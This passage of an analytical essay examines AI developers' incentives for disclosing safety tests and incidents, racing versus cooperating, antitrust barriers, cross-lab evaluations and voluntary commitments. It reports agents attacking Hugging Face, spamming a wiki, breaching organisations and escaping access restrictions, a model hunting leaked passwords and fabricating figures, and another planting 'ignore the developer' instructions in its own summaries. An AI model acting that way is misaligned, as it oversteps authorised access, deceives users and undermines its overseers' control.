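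Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five Frontier Model Forum members in the index, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If customers rewarded openness as the unravelling argument assumes, at least one of the five should have tried to stand out. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics companies are most secretive about.

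The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. These averages are hard to compare because the index changed between editions. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between the last two editions, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The group of companies also changed. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure that let companies publish additional information in reports written for the index.

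Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it stopped submitting a report, but that also made the company less open.

### Who discloses incidents first

Incidents can be easier to hide than test results. Customers expect a large developer to have test results, but they don't expect an incident in any particular week, so they aren't suspicious when it reports none. An incident is harder to hide, though, when it reaches somebody else's computers, because it leaves traces that outsiders can find.

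A purely self-interested developer will weigh the chance of exposure when deciding whether to disclose an incident. Suppose admitting the incident would do the developer 10 units of harm, while being found out would do 20 because the developer would also look dishonest. It will keep quiet if the chance of exposure is less than half. Better detection by outsiders would therefore also lead to more voluntary disclosure.

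The table lists several incidents that became public in 2026. If the exact date the developer learned of an incident is not available, the table gives the latest possible date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First public disclosure | Who disclosed first | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 3 days (8 for OpenAI's own disclosure) |
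| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts | Spring 2026 | Before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers | Roughly 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | By 16 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
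| An OpenAI model uploads an image to search for it | January 2026 | By 16 September | 16 September | OpenAI | About 8 months |
| OpenAI's agents share a workbook on the public internet | April 2026 | By 16 September | 16 September | OpenAI | About 5 months |

OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after connecting it to its own models. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a blog post by an engineer who spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars, called this account and another from the same week unusually candid. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own role. Some of OpenAI's staff had also seen warning signs in May, so it is generous to say that the company learned of its models' role only in July.

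The German wiki episode is the clearest case of a developer withholding information. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

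Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* gives the company's two reasons: the activity did not amount to a security incident, and it resembled behaviour OpenAI had already reported. The second reason doesn't account for people wanting to know how often misbehaviour happens as well as what kinds are possible. They can't find out how often it happens if a developer reports only the first case of each kind.

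Outsiders revealed another incident besides the wiki. According to The Business Times, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after third parties had reported it.

Anthropic's disclosure suggests the opposite. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company itself revealed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations. It did so nine days after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, when the chance that someone would look for similar cases must have seemed higher.

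Developers may disclose an incident late partly because they were slow to notice it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the incidents it released on 16 September as behaviour observed "in the last six months", although the earliest, an upload, happened in October 2025. If that is literally true, nobody noticed the upload for at least four and a half months, though the wording may just be loose. A developer cannot disclose what its monitoring missed, and a rule that counts days from discovery does not shorten this delay.

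Other developers besides OpenAI have been slow to disclose incidents. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The table is also far from complete. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. That count comes from a plaintiff, and the public record is biased towards incidents that outsiders could detect or that developers were willing to admit.

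### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

After the wiki report, OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. On 16 September, OpenAI published its rules, which cover misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

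Under its reporting rules, OpenAI says it will disclose unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and unplanned coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. An incident qualifies even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The wiki posts would seem to qualify, and neither of OpenAI's reasons for withholding them would justify doing so under these rules.

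Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then look into what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, go on a slower track. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

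Twelve business days is a great improvement on the eleven months the October upload took. But Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* notes that the slow track has no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face attack on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the incidents most likely to have hurt outsiders have no deadline. Complex cases take longer to investigate, and OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it has finished. A deadline for that notice would protect outsiders better.

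The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to regulators, not the public, and that the wiki posts don't clearly fit any of the categories. OpenAI's rules could therefore reveal incidents that the European code misses.

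OpenAI released six incident reports along with the rules. In one, a model searched public code on GitHub for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use throwaway email accounts, and finally made up the company earnings it could not find. In another, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to ignore the developer's messages into the summaries it kept of its own work. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

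These admissions are embarrassing, and a developer that cared only about its image would not have volunteered them. Making them also carried fairly little risk, because none of the six reported incidents had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times. Outsiders disclosed the OpenAI incidents in the table that happened on other people's systems. OpenAI warned that its reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

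If OpenAI reliably publishes every incident that meets criteria set in advance, rather than deciding case by case, a month with few reports suggests that few such incidents occurred. Outsiders cannot currently check whether it does this, because OpenAI's staff decide which flagged cases to publish and rejected cases leave no public trace. A yearly count of flagged, published and rejected cases would help, even without the details. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and The Indian Express adds that the company is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

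### Good reasons to withhold

OpenAI's rules allow it to delay publishing details for security, legal and responsible-disclosure reasons. Responsible disclosure is a long-standing practice in computer security of reporting a flaw to whoever can repair it before making it public. If an agent has broken into a company through a flaw that hundreds of other companies share, publishing the method before they can repair it would invite more break-ins. Publishing the exact wording of a request that gets past a model's biological safeguards would carry a similar risk.

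Early findings can also be wrong. A developer that blames its own model for an intrusion may find a week later that a human attacker was responsible. By then the attacker has had a week to disappear, and other companies have spent time defending against the wrong threat. Test results carry the more ordinary risk that a badly configured test produces a score the developer later has to correct.

Privacy is a third concern, and withholding results can protect people outside the company. The records of an agent's work may contain customers' files, passwords or messages. After the Hugging Face attack, publishing everything the agents had copied would have done further harm to the people whose data they had accessed.

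These are good reasons to withhold details, but they rarely justify hiding that an incident happened. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems, it withheld its customers' data but told users enough to protect themselves. Similarly, a developer can usually name the type of system its model reached and the precautions others should take, then publish the technical account once the affected parties have fixed their systems. If even a short notice would help attackers, the developer can report privately to a regulator.

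Developers can make the same kind of compromise with test results by publishing how many attacks their safeguards stopped, who ran the test and how long the testers had, while keeping the successful attacks secret. Researchers would not have enough information to repeat the test, and someone outside the company would still have to see the full record to confirm the numbers. But readers would at least know that a test took place, which they could not learn from DeepSeek's system card.

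## Competition and cooperation among developers

In the earlier example, a test that delayed a release cost the developer an extra 8, perhaps because customers signed up with a faster rival. But the developer loses those customers only if the rival doesn't delay its own release to run a similar test. Whether a test is worth running for the developer therefore depends partly on what other developers do, and they face the same choice.

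### Why both developers rush

Suppose two developers of similar ability, A and B, are about to release competing models. Each can test thoroughly or rush. The table shows their profits in arbitrary units, with A's profit first.

| | B tests thoroughly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If developer B tests, developer A earns 6 by testing and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 2 by testing and 3 by rushing. Rushing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that A earns more by rushing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested.

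Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe responsible AI development as a collective action problem. Developers would all be better off if they cooperated, which here only means taking proper precautions, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. They can still compete in every other way. If they all rush, they end up in about the same competitive positions, but with riskier models.

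Now suppose a developer that rushes has to pay a penalty of 3. Rushing then earns it 5 if its rival tests and nothing if its rival rushes, while testing earns it 6 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival rushes. Both developers therefore test, and neither pays the penalty. With a penalty of only 1.5, a developer would still rush if its rival tested, since it would earn 6.5 instead of 6, but it would test if its rival rushed, since it would earn 2 instead of 1.5. One would probably rush while the other tested. In this example, the penalty has to be more than 2 for both to test.

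Drug companies, like AI developers, profit from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make safety failures expensive enough to deter them, through fines, damages or lost sales.

The argument assumes that being first is valuable, which Askell and colleagues admit may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If rushing ahead of a careful rival earned 5 instead of 8, neither developer would want to break an agreement to test.

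The table also leaves out harm to everyone else. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race for a large prize, in which developers that skip safety work move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping safety work doubles a developer's speed, the developers have a collective action problem when the chance of disaster is between 50% and about 83%. Below 50%, they do better even as a group by skipping it. Han and colleagues describe this as socially preferable, but their calculation counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it could favour skipping safety work at a 40% chance of disaster even if the result would be terrible for other people.

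Real developers compete repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because they can retaliate against a rival that cheats. In Han and colleagues' model, however, adding developers that copy their rival's last move did not make the race safer. A developer that always rushes can still beat a careful one to the big prize, so the threat of retaliation in the next round does little to deter it.

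### Five factors that help developers cooperate

Askell and colleagues assume that a developer will test if it expects to earn more by testing than by rushing. If p is the probability that its rival tests, the condition for the developers in the table is

6p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 3(1 − p).

No probability satisfies this condition. Even a developer that is certain its rival will test does better by rushing, so trust alone cannot solve the problem. But suppose customers become warier, so that rushing ahead of a careful rival earns 5 instead of 8. A developer will then test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test.

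Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, which means each developer is more confident that the others will cooperate. The other four change the payoffs. In the example with warier customers, each change in this table, made alone, lowers the confidence a developer needs to cooperate from 50% to 33%.

| Factor | Outcome it affects | Change in the developer's payoff |
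|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both test | From 6 to 7 |
| Low exposure | It tests while its rival rushes | From 2 to 2.5 |
| Low advantage | It rushes while its rival tests | From 5 to 4 |
| Shared downside | Both rush | From 3 to 2.5 |

Developers can build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to high standards and working on tests together, according to OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research. Trust did not seem high in 2026, when companies had become less open about their models and OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' posts on the German wiki. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that voluntary standards will work better if outside evaluators are based permanently inside each company and can verify what it does, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3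 steps to pace AI development*.

The shared upside grows when customers pay more for safe products or when developers can use each other's safety research. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That benefit would be huge, but most of it would go to the public. Developers would gain much less, so the benefit gives them less reason to cooperate than its size suggests.

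Exposure is what a careful developer loses when others are careless. It is low when careless companies can't sell their products. For example, when the European Union restricted lead in electronics, manufacturers that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from competitors that didn't, because those competitors could no longer sell there. Exposure was probably high among frontier developers in 2026. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close together, since either can overtake the other by cutting corners.

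A company that makes USB connectors gains no advantage by ignoring the standard, because its connectors won't fit anything. Governments can make rushing AI development similarly unattractive by banning it, and cheaper safety tests would reduce the temptation to rush. But the advantage of being first may be growing. Amodei says developers have begun to use AI to build its successors. If so, a small lead could turn into a large one. Askell and colleagues had warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played only once, with little time to punish anyone who rushed.

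Cooperation in 2026 was most clearly favoured by the risk that an accident at one developer would hurt them all. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, since another accident at any of them could have hurt the whole industry. The Hugging Face attack may have had a similar but weaker effect on AI developers. Amodei cited it in his call for a slowdown, and warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

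Fear of a common disaster may not be enough, however. The nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be why it has a better record than Responsible Care, a chemical industry self-regulation programme without such backing.

### When cooperation hurts the public

Suppose two developers each discover an embarrassing weakness common to all current models. If only one publishes the finding, it wins customers by seeming honest. If both publish, customers of both demand expensive repairs.

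| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 4, 4 | 7, 2 |
| A stays silent | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Publishing earns A 4 instead of 2 if B publishes, and 7 instead of 6 if B stays silent. Both therefore publish, although both would earn more if neither did. Suppose other people gain 5 from each published finding, because they can protect themselves. Society then gains 18 if both developers publish and 12 if both stay silent. If the developers agreed to stay silent, each would gain an extra 2 and everyone else would lose 10. They could present such an agreement as an industry reporting standard that leaves out this kind of weakness.

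Developers have the same kind of incentives when deciding whether to stay silent as when deciding whether to rush. In both cases they would gain by cooperating, but each is tempted not to. The public wants them to cooperate on testing but not on staying silent. Askell and colleagues compare this with a price war, which is a collective action problem for the companies but good for their customers.

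Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to end that sort of competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm. Both the government and private companies can sue, and the companies can normally claim three times their losses.

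Antitrust law creates a problem for developers that want to pause together. Suppose several agree that if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, all will stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The agreement could get them out of the race to release models, but a court might treat it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output.

Felstead considers four versions of this idea, which the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer that pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure, has made no agreement and faces little legal risk. A contract among developers to pause together is much riskier. If each developer instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells them all to pause when one model fails, a court may be more willing to hear their reasons, though the effect on output is the same. A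 pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that fear of antitrust action also deters collaboration that is probably legal, such as joint testing and the exchange of incident reports. Developers can't be sure how a court would rule, and even a successful defence is expensive. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety coordination they would allow. Felstead suggests that similar fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, when they tested each other's models in 2025, tested only released ones. A wish to keep new products secret would explain this just as well. Companies that don't want to cooperate can also use antitrust law as an excuse, so developers' complaints are weak evidence of how much cooperation the law prevents.

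Among other remedies, Felstead proposes expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under the Act, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Because the Act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.

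Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without violating antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could issue new guidelines more quickly, but private plaintiffs could still sue. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. Under those guidelines, they had promised not to challenge research partnerships if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. Felstead doubts that this protection would help frontier developers.

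The example of the two silent developers suggests that an exemption should let developers warn each other about a danger but should not protect an agreement to hide the danger from everyone else. The exemption could still cover temporary secrecy during responsible disclosure.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in a modest way in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the tests through the companies' commercial APIs, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't block the tests.

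*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude-based agent played users in thousands of simulated conversations. When the background instructions encouraged it, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help to people who said they wanted to plan a terrorist attack or buy nuclear materials. A simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved similarly but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, and the models sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions.

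In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke false statements. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made things up more often.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published results favorable to the other. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI reported that Claude beat all of OpenAI's models on one test of conflicting instructions. This suggests that the companies weren't just using the exercise to advertise. But they exchanged results before publication, which helped them catch misunderstandings and also gave each a chance to object.

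The results are not a reliable ranking. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, and in about 6% of conversations GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the unfamiliar tools. Anthropic left out o3-pro because that model didn't work with the software, and had no access to the models' private reasoning. Claude assigned the scores and usually wasn't told which model it was judging. Both companies warned that such artificial situations don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Because some filters were relaxed, the tests also don't show how well the finished products would have blocked harmful requests.

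The exercise had a more basic weakness as a remedy for racing, because all six models were already on sale and a bad result couldn't delay a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. To affect a decision to rush, the companies would have to test each other's models before release, when they would have more to hide and more to lose. Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought that publishing the tests for anyone to use could reach more developers.

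Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum is harder to judge. The Forum, which also runs a fund for independent safety research, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how the members share information. They may be warning each other about new jailbreaks within hours, which would make everyone safer. They could also be agreeing on which problems to keep from the public, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

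### Racing and pausing in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the safety framework it rewrote in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The race model predicts this. A developer with a long lead can stop to test and still release first, but one that is level with its rivals may earn 2 while they earn 8 if it does the same. Askell and colleagues had noted that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. The change makes commercial sense, but it removes the promise in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners.

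Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in response to the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November.

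In the simple version of the race, neither company would have paused without an agreement, but the payoffs had changed. If OpenAI had continued and its agents had broken into another company, it would have risked more lawsuits and a worse reception for its share offering. That threat works like the penalty of 3. The companies also paused at around the same time, which reduced what each could lose to the other, and the people in charge may simply have been alarmed. The pauses show that developers can stop briefly without a treaty, but they are poor evidence that a developer would stop because of a bad test result alone, since agents had already attacked outsiders.

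In September, Amodei (2026) called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He did not ask them to stop training. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian countries. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, the difficulty Felstead had described. Employees of frontier developers also wrote about the subject in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They could make it harder for developers to rush by refusing to take part.

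Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei, and Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal tests.

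In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in a rule that slows everyone down, because the rule helps preserve its lead. A slowdown could protect the public as well as Anthropic's market share, so this interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic set the limits.

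Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If developers could be relied on to do this, they would have no collective action problem to solve. One delay shows that companies sometimes find caution worthwhile, but they may act differently when a rival is about to launch and no one has yet seen anything go wrong.

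President Trump, thinking of a race between countries, rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports, although his administration later got six companies to sign a voluntary safety accord. If he is right about how much winning matters, an agreement among American developers leaves them vulnerable to Chinese competitors. Amodei shares some of this concern and wants tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. This approach reduces trust abroad. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

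Amodei has since published a second essay with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among them a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A legal limit would avoid the antitrust problem. With a large enough penalty, it would also remove the reward for going faster than other developers, at least for developers the law can reach.

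## What voluntary commitments have delivered

Where no law penalizes rushing, the public has to rely on developers' promises. In the race between developers A and B, each would test thoroughly if the penalty for rushing were more than 2. A promise to test can create such a penalty without a regulator, because customers, employees and journalists may punish a developer that breaks it.

A promise has this effect only if it is specific enough for people to agree on whether the developer has broken it. Outsiders must also be able to see a breach, and the developer must stand to lose something from one, such as a contract or a valued researcher.

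A weakness in one condition makes the others more important. Suppose outsiders notice half of all breaches, and in half of those cases the commitment's wording is vague enough for the developer to avoid a penalty. The developer is then penalized for only a quarter of its breaches, so each penalty must be 8 to deter it as well as a certain penalty of 2 would.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

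In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make eight commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Some of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) were fairly specific. Companies promised to red-team major new models, with help from independent experts, and to publish a report on every significant release that covered the safety evaluations they had run, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial tests. Other commitments specified almost nothing. For example, companies would "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

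The commitment to publish reports applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose model matched GPT-4 without surpassing it did not have to publish a report, however dangerous the model was. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model, so the commitment also covered companies that were behind the leaders. Neither version set a deadline for the reports.

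No one was responsible for enforcing the voluntary commitments. Fortune (2023) noted that some called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The commitments outlasted the administration that obtained them, unlike Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded.

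Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on only 75.6% of them, partly because the commitments were ambiguous. This ambiguity also makes it easier for a company to dispute an accusation that it broke a commitment.

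The companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Anthropic came second with 80%. Apple did worst with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on the promise to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. Many got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models, but the eight companies that did make them still averaged 83.9%. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, either of which is the lowest for the eight promises. The difference is consistent with a discrepancy over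 Palantir, which scores 0% in their text and 100% in their detailed results.

These scores depend entirely on what companies chose to publish. Only the commitment on public reports required them to publish anything, so a company may have protected its model weights well without disclosing how. Nondisclosure is less likely to explain the scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. As Wang and colleagues point out, companies have good reason to advertise such rewards, since publicity brings in more reports.

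The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Companies would have described their models' abilities even without a promise, because that helps sell them. A promise could have made a difference to the reporting of safety evaluations, but the other eleven companies provided no adequate evidence that it had. Some of those eleven develop few models of their own, so they had less to report.

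A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed what a company does. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and those that signed in September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it signed.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

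The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from South Korea, France, China and the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

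Each company's main commitment was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, a specific promise that anyone could check. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the companies agreed to use their frameworks to define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and to explain how they had chosen them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

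That last promise is the strongest in the document and the hardest to hold a company to. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why, so it can weaken its safeguards without breaking the promise. Anthropic made such a change when it rewrote its pause pledge.

The commitments probably led more companies to write safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, which is consistent with this but doesn't show how many signatories met the deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, so its main contribution was to spread the practice to other companies.

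Two other commitments in the Seoul text are looser and have no deadline. Companies promised "public transparency" about how they carry out their commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models' risks.

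### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free and published nothing about its safety tests, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card, its version of a system card, because it considered the release "experimental". Six days later, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model.

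Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety pledges. In an open letter published by PauseAI, they wrote that releasing a model without details of its safety tests "sets a dangerous precedent", TIME reported. The company replied that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

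The critics were right that the promises covered this model. Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement had called it state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks, and according to Fortune (2025), it almost certainly fell under the 2023 commitments too. Neither set of commitments exempts experimental releases, and calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous if anyone can use it for free. The introduction to the 2023 commitments also describes a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, which includes publishing the results of risk assessments.

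In Google's defence, neither text says when a report must appear. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, as well as separate reports on dangerous capabilities. A company that updates a model every few weeks could reasonably argue that a full report on each preview would soon be out of date. A late card also does little harm if the company finished its tests before release. It would be more worrying if the card was late because the tests were, but its publication date doesn't show whether that happened.

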